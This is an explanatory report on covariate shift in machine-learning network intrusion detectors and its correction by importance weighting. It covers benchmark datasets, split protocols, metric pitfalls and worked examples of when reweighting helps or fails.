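# Covariate shift in machine-learning intrusion detectors and its correction by importance weighting

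## Intrusion classifiers, changing traffic and the importance weight

A network intrusion detection system is software that monitors the traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. Long-established tools such as Snort and Suricata compare traffic with signatures, which are rules that each describe a known attack. Developers of a learned detector instead fit a statistical classifier to past traffic known to be harmless or hostile, then apply it to new traffic, hoping it will also catch attacks for which nobody has written a rule. Published results for these classifiers are often close to perfect. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) contrasts these results with the fact that real intrusions often go unnoticed for weeks or months.

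Faulty testing accounts for some of that contrast. Another cause is that traffic differs between networks and changes from month to month on the same network, so a classifier in use receives connections unlike those in its training data. Covariate shift is one form of this change, in which the mix of connections changes but a connection with given characteristics remains as likely to be an attack as before. The standard correction is importance weighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new traffic and less to those that do not.

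### From packets to a label

Encryption now hides the contents of most network packets from an observer, so learned detectors usually work on flows, which are records that each summarise one network connection by features such as its duration, its byte and packet counts, and its protocol flags. Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026), in *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, describe how a program called a flow meter builds these records. The meter captures packets at one point in the network, timestamps them, and groups those that have the same source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and transport protocol. It closes a record when the connection ends, when no packet has arrived for a set time (typically 15 to 30 seconds on a busy network), or when the connection has been open for a maximum period, often 5 to 30 minutes. It computes statistics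 of packet size, timing and volume from the grouped packets. Some detectors add features that span several flows, such as the number of different ports a machine has contacted in the last minute, which is high during a scan.

The meter's settings affect the features. A short idle timeout splits a session with natural pauses into several flows. A meter that samples one packet in N overstates the gaps between packets and misses some very short flows. Two networks with the same users and attackers could therefore yield different features only because their operators configured the meters differently.

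Each training flow also needs a label, benign or attack. Because reliable labels are hard to obtain on a live network, much of the public intrusion data comes from testbeds, where researchers launch attacks from known machines at recorded times and label the flows accordingly. Testbed traffic is less realistic, and Pekár and colleagues warn that models trained only on laboratory traffic often perform a good deal worse in production.

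A learning algorithm searches the labelled flows for a rule that maps features to labels with few errors. Intrusion research often uses two kinds of classifier. A support vector machine (SVM) separates benign from attack flows with a boundary that leaves the widest possible margin on either side. The boundary can curve if the SVM uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two flows are. A neural network passes the features through successive layers of sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors.

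### Covariate, label and concept shift

Source traffic is the labelled traffic on which developers train the classifier. Target traffic is the traffic, usually unlabelled, on which they deploy or test it. Write x for the features of a flow and y for its label. The joint distribution of features and labels factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) describes how common each kind of flow is, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label for a flow with features x. In the other factorisation, p(y) gives the shares of attack and benign flows, and p(x|y) describes what the flows of each class look like. If source and target differ, at least one factor in each factorisation must differ too, and the three standard kinds of shift are distinguished by which factor stays fixed.

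Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. Suppose large overnight transfers make up 5% of flows on the source network and 40% on the target network, because the target company backs up its servers to a remote site. If a transfer with given features is equally likely to be data theft on both networks, the change is covariate shift.

Under label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, attacks might make up one flow in eight on a testbed but one in a thousand on an office network, with attackers using the same tools and users having the same habits on both. Such a gap is realistic, since Pekár and colleagues put the usual ratio of benign to malicious samples in security tasks at 100 to 1 or even 1000 to 1, far higher than in most benchmark datasets.

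Label shift, a change in the share of attacks, changes the overall mix of features, but in general it also changes p(y|x), which covariate shift assumes stays fixed. Suppose that 90% of attacks and 1% of benign flows involve a burst of failed logins. By Bayes' rule, a flow with such a burst is an attack with probability 0.99 where half of all flows are attacks, but only 0.48 where one flow in a hundred is an attack. The two kinds of shift coincide only when the features separate attacks from benign flows perfectly, because then p(y|x) is 0 or 1 whatever the share of attacks.

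Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). For example, hundreds of short, near-identical remote logins from one machine might always have been password guessing on the source network, but on the target network administrators use a tool that configures servers through such logins, so flows with the same features are now mostly benign. This kind of change can be undetectable in unlabelled traffic. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) notes that a classifier's decision boundary can become invalid while the observed distribution of the data stays the same.

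Papers use these terms differently, so it helps to check each one's definitions. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) lists "data drift" and "source 1 concept drift" among the terms other works use for covariate shift, and reserves "concept shift" for a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), a study of detectors that adapt to changing traffic, uses "concept drift" for any change in p(x, y), including covariate shift. Its main example is a change in benign traffic that sharply raises the number of false alarms. Such a change could be covariate shift or concept shift as this report defines them, and importance weighting is appropriate only for covariate shift.

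### The identity behind reweighting

A loss function ℓ(h(x), y) measures the error of a classifier h when it answers h(x) and the true label is y. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Classifiers can be compared by their expected risk, which is their average loss over flows drawn from a given distribution. An operator wants low risk on target traffic, but ordinary training minimises the average loss on source flows, which estimates the risk on source traffic.

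Under covariate shift the two risks have a simple relation. Since p(y|x) is the same for both kinds of traffic, it needs no subscript:

R_target(h) = ∫ Σ_y ℓ(h(x), y) p(y|x) p_target(x) dx

= ∫ Σ_y (p_target(x) / p_source(x)) ℓ(h(x), y) p(y|x) p_source(x) dx

The second line multiplies and divides by p_source(x) to rewrite the target risk as an average over source traffic. This average is the expected value of w(x) ℓ(h(x), y), where w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x) is the importance weight. The weight is above 1 for flows that are more common in target traffic than in source traffic, and below 1 for flows that are less common. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the same derivation and relates it to importance sampling, an older technique for computing an average under one distribution from samples of another.

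If source traffic is 80% web browsing and 20% bulk transfers, and target traffic is 40% browsing and 60% transfers, the importance weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for browsing and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for transfers. A classifier that errs on 2% of browsing flows and 20% of transfers has a source error of 5.6% and a target error of 12.8%. Weighting the source errors gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 2% + 0.2 × 3 × 20% = 12.8%, which equals the target error.

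In practice one has n labelled source flows and replaces the expected value by their average:

(1/n) Σ_i w(x_i) ℓ(h(x_i), y_i)

Training a classifier to minimise this sum is called reweighting, or importance-weighted empirical risk minimisation in Kimura and Hino. It is appealing for intrusion detection because w depends only on the features. An operator can easily record unlabelled target traffic, and methods such as kernel mean matching can then estimate the weights from the training and target features without any target labels.

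The identity holds on two conditions, one of which is that p(y|x) is the same in source and target traffic. If p(y|x) differs, the weighted average estimates the risk on hypothetical traffic that has the target's features but the source's p(y|x). A classifier trained on that average may therefore fit the hypothetical traffic rather than the target's real traffic, and more accurate weights do not correct this.

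The other condition, overlap, is that every kind of flow found in target traffic must also occur in source traffic. Where p_source(x) is zero and p_target(x) is not, the ratio is undefined and there is no training flow to weight. A protocol that runs only on the target network violates this condition. Sugiyama and Kawanabe, in *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, the opening chapter of their book on covariate shift, assume that the ratio is finite everywhere, which excludes such cases. Near-violations also cause problems. If a kind of flow makes up one in a million source flows and one in a hundred target flows, its weight is 10,000, and a handful of records can dominate the training.

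The method goes back to Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, a general statistics paper that mentions sample surveys and the design of experiments as applications. Shimodaira showed that, for large samples, the density ratio is the best weight when the model is misspecified, meaning that no rule in the model family is correct for all kinds of traffic, so reducing errors in one region increases them in another. When the family does contain the correct rule, equal weights are best for large samples. For moderate samples, the best weighting lies somewhere between the two. Even when both conditions hold, then, weighting may not improve a given detector.

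### The benchmark data

Early experiments on shift in intrusion detection relied on the KDD Cup 1999 data, prepared for a machine-learning contest that year. According to UCI's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, the description of the contest task, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran a simulated United States Air Force local network in 1998, attacked it repeatedly and recorded nine weeks of traffic, seven for training and two for testing. The contest data contain one record per connection, labelled as normal or as a specific type of attack. The attacks fall into four categories: denial of service, probing, remote break-ins, and local users who gain administrator rights. In *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Farran, Saunders and Niranjan (2010) count 4,898,424 training records and 311,029 test records, with 41 features each. Other counts differ by a few records.

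These data were attractive for work on shift because the training and test data differ by design. The training records include 24 types of attack, and the test records add 14 that do not occur in training. UCI states that the two sets follow different probability distributions. Farran and colleagues, who applied the weight w(x) to these data, also mention the data's size, the published scores of the contest winners and the shortage of public alternatives.

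The data are an imperfect example of covariate shift because the new attack types may violate Farran and colleagues' assumption that p(y|x) is unchanged. According to UCI, some experts believe that most novel attacks are variants of known ones. If the new attacks have features similar to those of known attacks, weighting can emphasise the relevant training flows. If their features match those of only normal connections in the training data, p(y|x) has changed. If the training data contain nothing similar, the overlap that weighting requires is missing.

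Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues (2009), in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, found that 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records are duplicates. By their counts, attacks make up about 80% of both sets as distributed, but 24% of the distinct training records and 38% of the distinct test records. Removing duplicates is sensible on other grounds, but it introduces a difference in the share of attacks between the two sets. Their replacement, NSL-KDD, has 125,973 training and 22,544 test records. It drops the duplicates and deliberately over-represents records that were hard for trained classifiers to classify, so its distribution depends on the selection procedure as well as the traffic.

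Three newer datasets appear in most recent work:

- UNSW-NB15, which UNSW, an Australian university, generated in its Canberra cyber range by mixing normal activity with synthetic attacks, has 2,540,044 records, nine types of attack and 49 features including the class label.
- CIC-IDS2017, according to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, covers five working days in July 2017 on a testbed that imitated 25 users, with only benign traffic on the Monday and different attacks on each later day; Campos counts 2.8 million flows with 78 features.
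- CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a joint project of the same institute and Canada's Communications Security Establishment, is larger, with 16 million flows and 79 features by Campos's count, and AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lists 50 attacking machines against an organisation of 420 PCs and 30 servers.

Researchers often train on one of these datasets and test on another to imitate a move between networks. Importance weighting requires both datasets to have the same features, but UNSW-NB15 and the two Canadian datasets define theirs differently, so an experimenter must first recompute or discard some of them. Campos reports that CICFlowMeter, the flow meter used to produce the Canadian datasets, split some connections wrongly and introduced mislabelled flows, and so uses a corrected version of the 2017 data, CNS-IDS2017. If such labelling errors are more frequent in one dataset than in the other, they look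 exactly like concept shift.

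## Measuring how much a detector loses on different traffic

A tester can measure how much performance a detector loses by scoring it on flows similar to the training data and again on flows that differ from it. The gap between the two scores depends on how the tester splits the data and which metric the tester uses, and published studies vary in both.

### What to record

A detector gives each flow a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Recall is the share of attack flows that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign flows that do. Neither changes merely because attacks become rarer. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, does. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and a fraction π of attacks among all flows,

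precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) tested LightGBM, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, on CIC-IDS2017. On randomly chosen test flows, of which about 20% were attacks, it had a recall of 0.998, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a precision above 0.99. If one flow in a thousand were an attack, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 0.50, so half of all alarms would be false. This is why El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, warn that even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm analysts.

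Most papers report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and so, like precision, depends on the share of attacks in the traffic. Some papers compute F1 separately for benign and attack flows and then average the two scores, weighted by class size. This average can hide a complete failure to detect attacks. Bouke and colleagues tested on attack families absent from the training data and found a weighted F1 above 0.998 with a recall of zero.

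Accuracy, the share of all flows classified correctly, misleads in the same way. If one flow in a thousand is an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate, and if most flows are attacks, a detector that always raises one also scores well. The scores of these two trivial rules on the same test set are a useful baseline. With equal numbers of attack and benign flows, for example, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67.

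Overall recall can also hide large differences between attacks. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) trained LightGBM on traffic from internet-connected devices, using only flow-behaviour features such as volume and timing. Overall recall was 89%, and the model caught 99.9% of denial-of-service flows. But it caught only 36% of flows from ARP spoofing, in which an attacker intercepts local traffic by posing as another machine, and none of the DNS beaconing, in which malware contacts its controller through ordinary-looking name lookups.

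A useful record contains recall for each attack type, the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, and precision recomputed at the attack rate the operator expects. The tester should set the threshold using source data, since an operator without target labels could not tune it on target data. Adjusting the threshold after deployment is a separate remedy.

### Random splits

The least strict protocol is the random split. The tester shuffles all flows and puts, say, 70% into the training set and 30% into the test set, or divides them into ten parts and tests on each in turn. The result estimates how well the detector performs on new flows from the same attacks, machines and days.

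Randomly splitting flows 70/30 into training and test sets makes for an easy test because flows from one attack closely resemble each other. A password-guessing tool may open thousands of connections that differ only slightly in duration and size. About 70% of them end up in the training set, so the classifier only has to recognise the rest of an attack it has already seen. Even an attack of ten flows has only about a six-in-a-million chance of falling entirely into the test set.

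Some flows are exact copies of others. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) counts 2,016,862 distinct feature vectors in a dataset of 2,540,047 rows, so about one row in five repeats another. The paper keeps identical rows on the same side of the split, but near-copies and other flows from the same attack can still appear on both sides.

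Features computed over several flows add to the problem, because neighbouring flows share most of the traffic used to compute them. According to *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, the gap between scores on shuffled and chronological splits grows as these features are computed over longer windows.

Campos first reproduced the usual practice on CIC-IDS2017, training and testing a random forest on a 70/30 random split. With default settings, the forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, reached an F1 of 0.997, the same as in an earlier published study.

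### Holding out whole attack campaigns

A stricter test puts all flows from an attack campaign in either the training set or the test set. Campos trained on all campaigns but one, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for each campaign. The public datasets lack campaign identifiers, so Campos separated some attacks by day. Campos reduced the number of benign flows in the training sets but kept the original proportions in the test sets. The classifiers were random forests and XGBoost, a method in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

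The table gives Campos's F1 scores for distinguishing attacks from benign flows. The scores for the campaign tests are the best obtained across four limits on tree depth, so they slightly overstate the classifiers' performance.

| Test data | Training data | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Same dataset, random split | 0.997 | not reported |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Same dataset, campaigns held out | 0.519 | 0.596 |
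| CNS-IDS2017 (corrected) | Same dataset, campaigns held out | 0.905 | 0.949 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Same dataset, campaigns held out | 0.767 | 0.580 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | CIC-IDS2017 | 0.776 | 0.381 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.459 | 0.274 |

On CIC-IDS2017, F1 fell from 0.997 to at best 0.596, and the detector missed more than half of the attack flows. The drop cannot be attributed to leakage alone, meaning the inflation in scores when related flows appear on both sides of the split, because the models and training data also differed. The score of 0.997 came from a random forest with default settings, and 0.596 came from a shallow XGBoost model trained on fewer benign flows. Holding out a campaign can also remove an attack tool from the training data. For instance, five denial-of-service tools count as five campaigns, so the classifier has to detect each one after training on the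 other four.

Faulty data explain much of the fall. With the corrected CNS-IDS2017 data and the same limit on tree depth, XGBoost's F1 with campaigns held out rose from 0.596 to 0.949, and its recall from 0.474 to 0.912. The labels are not the only difference, since the corrected dataset has 91 features instead of 78 and Campos kept only its successful attacks. Still, because the fall largely disappears with the corrected data, it is poor evidence that detectors cannot recognise new campaigns.

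Roy and Minu compared the two protocols more closely by using the same LightGBM model under both. Their dataset has 3.6 million flows, most of them from 126 packet captures. With 75 features, recall was 80.6% when they held out whole captures and 93.5% when they split flows at random, but the average of the F1 scores for attack and benign flows did not rise (88.4% against 88.0%). With behavioural features alone, the random split raised recall from 89.3% to 94.5% but lowered precision from 86.8% to 73.4%. A random split therefore does not necessarily inflate every score. When whole captures were held out, the averaged F1 also varied considerably with the choice of captures, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points over three divisions.

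Holding out campaigns does not remove artefacts that all campaigns on a testbed share. Roy and Minu got an averaged F1 of 99.3% on held-out captures after adding timestamps to the features, because the dataset's creators had recorded each type of attack in its own period. Bouke and colleagues found that a single feature in UNSW-NB15, the source's time-to-live, almost separates attack traffic from benign traffic. Time-to-live is a counter that each router lowers by one, so its value depends on the sender's operating system and distance. An attack flow ranks above a benign flow on this feature with probability 0.989, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

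Such artefacts may help explain why some scores barely fall. On UNSW-NB15 with campaigns held out, Campos's random forest still had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of benign flows classified correctly) of 99.3%. Roy and Minu recommend removing addresses and absolute timestamps before training.

### Splitting by time

In a time split, the tester trains the detector on earlier traffic and tests it on later traffic. This most closely resembles an operator leaving a detector running on the same network. It also keeps most campaigns whole, splitting only those that span the boundary.

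Bouke and colleagues trained on 150,000 flows from Monday to Thursday of CIC-IDS2017 and tested on 100,000 from Friday. LightGBM's weighted F1 fell from 0.999 in the random test to 0.51. It detected 8% of the attack flows and raised false alarms on 0.02% of the benign ones. A random forest detected 28% of the attacks. These results provide little evidence about gradual change, because the dataset covers only five days and the attacks differ from day to day. Friday's attacks were distributed denial of service and port scanning, which the earlier days only partly covered. Unfamiliar attacks seem more likely than the passage of a day to have caused most of the loss.

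A time split can also leak information from the test data into the detector. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* lists feature windows that overlap the boundary between training and test data, features scaled with statistics from the whole dataset, and thresholds calibrated on the test data. El Mahdaouy and colleagues advise computing the scaling from past data only.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

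A cross-dataset test changes the network, users, attack tools and often the flow meter at once. It is the closest substitute that public data allows for moving a detector to another network, although both datasets usually come from testbeds. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) also recommends tests on unseen devices and on a live gateway.

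*From Detection to Response* (2026) reports accuracies of 99.84% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 95.30% on UNSW-NB15 under the heading "Cross-Dataset Generalization". However, the system was adjusted to each dataset in turn, so these figures do not measure transfer from one to the other.

Campos's cross-dataset results depend heavily on the classifier and the direction. When trained on the 2017 dataset and tested on the 2018 one, the random forest had an F1 of 0.776 and XGBoost 0.381. In the reverse direction, they had 0.459 and 0.274. The random forest's recall was 0.683 in the first direction and 0.401 in the reverse, and its precision was 0.897 and 0.538. Despite the lower precision, Campos's balanced accuracies imply that the random forest falsely flagged a smaller share of benign flows in the reverse direction, about 8.5% compared with 11%.

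Precision fell mainly because attacks make up only 20% of the 2017 flows, compared with 58% of the 2018 test flows, from which Campos discarded most of the benign ones. If attacks had made up 58% of the flows in both tests, F1 in the reverse direction would have been about 0.55 instead of 0.46. At one attack per thousand flows, precision would be below 1% even in the better direction.

The choice of score matters as much in Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*. They trained three classifiers on UNSW-NB15 and on ToN-IoT, a dataset of traffic from connected household and industrial devices. For tests within a dataset, they split the data at random and used all available features. For tests across datasets, they could use only the seven features common to both: duration, protocol, service, and the bytes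 and packets in each direction. The random forest's accuracy was 95.1% within UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% within ToN-IoT. It fell to 38.1% when the model was trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on ToN-IoT, and to 39.5% in the other direction.

When moved to ToN-IoT, logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, had an accuracy of 77.8%, no better than a rule that flags every flow. Its recall of 0.998 and precision of 0.779 imply that about 78% of the test records were attacks and that it flagged almost every record. The size of the random forest's loss is also uncertain because Hossain and colleagues do not give its accuracy within each dataset on the seven features alone.

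Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model they fine-tuned on flows written out as text. They used versions of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 that other researchers had rebuilt from the original packets with identical features, and drew 50,000 attack and 50,000 benign flows from each. Within each dataset, the F1 scores of the two models differed by about 0.003, and all were above 0.97.

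When trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, XGBoost had an F1 of 0.812 and RoBERTa 0.658. Both detected 87% of the attacks, but XGBoost raised false alarms on 27% of benign flows and RoBERTa on 78%. RoBERTa's F1 was slightly lower than the 0.67 that would result from flagging every flow as an attack. With the datasets swapped, XGBoost's F1 was 0.073 and RoBERTa's was 0.060, and both models missed at least 96% of the attacks.

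Atif and Ali also tried removing features that might identify the testbed. XGBoost's same-dataset F1, on UNSW-NB15, was 0.997 with all three feature sets, so it gave no basis for choosing among them. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, XGBoost's F1 was 0.049, 0.028 and 0.812. They used the third set in the main comparison because it transferred best. Since that choice used target labels, an operator without them should expect an F1 below 0.812.

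Small models for industrial devices did worse in Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*. They trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on Edge-IIoTset and tested them, without retraining, on two other datasets, Gotham 2025 and WUSTL-IIoT-2021. All four models had an F1 of about 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset. When the test datasets kept their natural attack rates, F1 fell to 0.18–0.28 on Gotham (10.6% attacks) and 0.09–0.13 on WUSTL (7.3% attacks).

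The decision tree scored higher on WUSTL than on Gotham in samples that Hakim and colleagues call balanced (0.530 against 0.171), but lower at the natural attack rates (0.134 against 0.180). Much of this reversal comes from the share of attacks in the samples. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that the "balanced" samples contained about 37% attacks for WUSTL but only 10% for Gotham, almost Gotham's natural share. On WUSTL, the tree detected 97.6% of attacks at both the "balanced" and natural rates, but only because it flagged nearly every record.

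Guerra-Manzanares and Huang (2026), in *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection*, examined whether the choice of flow meter affects transfer. They processed the raw packets of four datasets of connected devices with Argus, Zeek and CICFlowMeter. Argus and Zeek describe the state of each connection, while CICFlowMeter relies more on packet statistics. For each tool, they trained four kinds of classifier on one dataset and tested them on the other three, with the threshold fixed at 0.5.

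When the classifiers were trained and tested on the same dataset, accuracy was about 0.9 with Argus and CICFlowMeter. With Zeek, it was nearly perfect for the tree-based classifiers but below 0.8 for the other two. When they were tested on a different dataset, accuracy was mostly around 0.5 with all three tools, usually with high recall and very low precision. Argus features gave slightly more consistent results. It is hard to say how close 0.5 is to guessing, because Guerra-Manzanares and Huang state in one place that the test sets kept their original class proportions and in another that the test sets were balanced.

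### Three explanations for a drop

A detector can score lower on a second test because that test removed leakage, because the two datasets differ in their labels or feature extraction, or because the traffic itself changed. Importance weighting can help only with some kinds of traffic change.

A tester can estimate leakage by scoring the same classifier twice within one dataset, once with a random split and once with campaigns held out, using the same features and settings. The held-out score is the fairer baseline for a cross-dataset test. By that standard, Campos's random forest lost little by moving between datasets. On the 2018 data it scored 0.776 after training on 2017 data and 0.767 after training on other 2018 campaigns. On the 2017 data it scored 0.459 after training on 2018 data and 0.519 after training on other 2017 campaigns. XGBoost lost much more, falling from 0.580 to 0.381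 on the 2018 data and from 0.596 to 0.274 on the 2017 data. These comparisons are rough, because the cross-dataset tests used only features common to both datasets and Campos does not give the tree depths for those tests. They still suggest that using 0.997 as the baseline would greatly overstate the effect of changing networks.

Differences in feature extraction are easiest to remove when the raw packets are available, because the tester can run the same meter with the same settings on both captures. Guerra-Manzanares and Huang did this, and Atif and Ali used features built this way. Both studies still found large losses, so mismatched features cannot fully explain them. Mismatched features may matter more in the WUSTL test. WUSTL records describe flows, while Edge-IIoTset records describe packets, and WUSTL has no TCP flags, so Hakim and colleagues filled those four features with zeros.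 Without the packets, a tester can at least restrict both datasets to the features they share and repeat the within-dataset test on those features.

Labels are harder to check. One dataset may count a failed attack attempt as an attack while another counts it as benign, and a flow meter can't correct that difference. With a corrected release such as CNS-IDS2017, the tester can see how much labels and flow construction can matter together. If there is no corrected release, the tester can inspect a sample of the missed attacks and false alarms by hand.

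If a loss remains after these checks, the most likely explanation is a real change in the traffic. If only the share of attacks changes, precision changes, but recall and the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold stay roughly the same. If recall or the false-alarm rate also changes, the flows themselves probably differ. There may be new attack types or different benign activity, or the same features may have a different meaning. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these causes, so the next step is to compare the features of the source and target traffic.

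## Why the classifier fails, and whether the change is covariate shift

A detector can lose accuracy on new traffic even when a flow with given features is as likely to be an attack as before. Its model may be too simple to fit every kind of traffic at once, or the target network may carry kinds of traffic that are missing from the training data. Importance weighting can correct the first problem but not the second. If the probability of attack given the features has changed, weighting can make the detector worse. An operator should therefore find out which of these has happened before estimating weights.

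### A rule that suits one kind of traffic

Suppose there are two kinds of traffic, A and B, for example from office PCs and busy servers respectively. The learning algorithm can choose between only two rules, such as a low and a high limit on how many connections a machine may open per minute. Rule 1 misclassifies 2% of A flows and 30% of B flows. Rule 2 misclassifies 10% of A flows and 5% of B flows.

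| | Source error (90% A, 10% B) | Target error (30% A, 70% B) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 4.8% | 21.6% |
| Rule 2 | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| Rule 1 on A, rule 2 on B | 2.3% | 4.1% |

Ordinary training picks rule 1, which has the lower source error. On target traffic, rule 1 makes more than three times as many errors as rule 2.

The importance weights are 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 for A and 0.7/0.1 = 7 for B. With these weights, the source errors become

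Rule 1: 0.9 × 1/3 × 2% + 0.1 × 7 × 30% = 21.6%

Rule 2: 0.9 × 1/3 × 10% + 0.1 × 7 × 5% = 6.5%

These equal the target errors, so weighted training picks rule 2 without using any target labels.

The more flexible model in the last row of the table can apply rule 1 to A and rule 2 to B. It has the lowest error on both mixes, so ordinary training already selects it and weighting does not change the choice. Its error still rises from 2.3% to 4.1% because B is harder to classify than A and the target contains more of it, and no choice of weights would remove that rise.

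Even with the simple model, weighting may not help when accuracy falls. Rule 1 is better whenever A makes up more than about 76% of traffic. If the mix moved only from 90/10 to 80/20, rule 1's error would rise from 4.8% to 7.6%. Correct weights would still select rule 1, because rule 2's error would be 9%.

### When a model has to compromise

The two-rule model is misspecified because neither rule is right for both kinds of traffic. Shimodaira found that density-ratio weights are the best choice for misspecified models when the sample is large. Storkey, in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), argues that the benefit is computational. Weighting lets a simple model fit well where the target data lie and poorly elsewhere. A richer model could fit everywhere, but it would require computing parameters for regions that contain no target data.

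A richer model also needs enough data. Only one source flow in ten is of kind B, and such a model may learn a poor rule from so few. Weighting has a similar problem, because it multiplies the influence of those flows by seven, so the result depends heavily on which ones happened to be in the training set.

How much importance weighting can help depends on how wrong the model is. *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions* (Wen, Yu and Greiner, 2014) illustrates this with a straight line fitted to a curve. If the curve bends sharply, a line that fits poorly overall can still fit one short stretch well, and weighting helps a great deal when the target data lie in that stretch. Weighting can gain very little when the curve is almost straight, because the best line is never far off, wherever the target data lie.

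They turn this into a test that needs no target data. The tester first decides how far the traffic mix could plausibly shift, then finds the weighting of the training data within that range that gives each candidate model its highest loss. If one model is best under every allowed weighting, ordinary unweighted training will, under mild conditions, also find such a model. The tester therefore compares the unweighted model's worst-case loss with the lowest worst-case loss in the model family. A gap means that no single model is best under every allowed weighting, so weighting could help.

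In the two-kinds example, let A's share range from 30% to 95%. Ordinary training picks rule 1, whose worst-case error over this range is 21.6%, even though rule 2's is only 9.75%. When the flexible model is available, ordinary training picks it, and no alternative has a worst-case error below its 4.1%.

Wen and colleagues tried the test on ten small datasets, four of them medical, with at most 1,523 records each. With a linear model, they found a significant gap on two datasets, about liver disorders and cars' fuel consumption, and weighting methods including KLIEP reduced the test loss on both. On datasets that the linear model already fitted fairly well, weighting gave no significant improvement and sometimes increased the loss. With a more flexible kernel model, the gaps were no longer significant. None of the data came from networks, but the tree ensembles common in intrusion research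 are far more flexible than a linear model, so they probably have less to gain from weighting.

### Traffic missing from the training data

Lack of overlap is a separate cause of failure. Suppose the target also carries a third kind of traffic, C, which never occurs in the source, and the target mix is 30% A, 50% B and 20% C. The weights for A and B are 1/3 and 5, and the weighted source errors are 15.6% for rule 1 and 5.5% for rule 2. These figures leave out C, which is a fifth of the target traffic. Depending on how each rule handles C, the true target error lies between 15.6% and 35.6% for rule 1, and between 5.5% and 25.5% for rule 2. The ranges overlap, so we cannot tell from the source data which rule is better. A more flexible model has the same problem, since it has no labelled C flows to learn from.

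A fixed procedure for collecting data can cause such gaps. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, give the example of a lender who has repayment records only for applicants whom a scoring model approved. A firewall has the same effect if it drops certain connections before the flow meter records them. If the target network has no such firewall, its detector will receive flows unlike any in the training data.

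The two datasets that Atif and Ali used show signs of poor overlap. Denial of service is almost the only attack category they share. Their packet counts also differ in range. UNSW-NB15 stores the number of incoming packets as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, whereas CSE-CIC-IDS2018 uses 32 bits. Atif and Ali take this as evidence that some CSE-CIC-IDS2018 flows are larger than any in UNSW-NB15.

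They then capped every feature at the 99.9th percentile of the UNSW-NB15 values. Capping keeps extreme values out of the model, but it also hides the lack of overlap, because a flow of a million packets then has the same packet count as the largest UNSW-NB15 flows. A tester should compare the ranges before capping.

New attack types do not explain every loss. The 2017 and 2018 Canadian datasets have the same features and attack types, but AdaBoost, another method that combines many weak classifiers, detected only 37% of the attack flows when Campos trained it on the 2017 data and tested it on the 2018 data.

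### Attacks cause the features

Whether covariate shift is plausible depends partly on whether the features causally determine the label or the label determines the features. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define covariate shift only for the first kind of problem, and label shift, which they call prior probability shift, only for the second. Storkey's example of the first kind is predicting lung cancer from a person's past smoking habits. A smoking ban may change how many people have each habit, but a person with given habits runs the same risk as before. Medical diagnosis is an example of the second kind, because the disease causes the symptoms.

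In intrusion detection, as in diagnosis, the label usually determines the features. For example, an attacker's decision to guess passwords produces a burst of short logins. The features determine the label by definition, however, if a dataset's creators label as a scan any machine that contacts more than a set number of ports. The direction can also be debatable. Moreno-Torres and colleagues say that in credit card fraud the cardholder's behaviour determines the label, but one could equally say that a thief's intentions determine the purchases.

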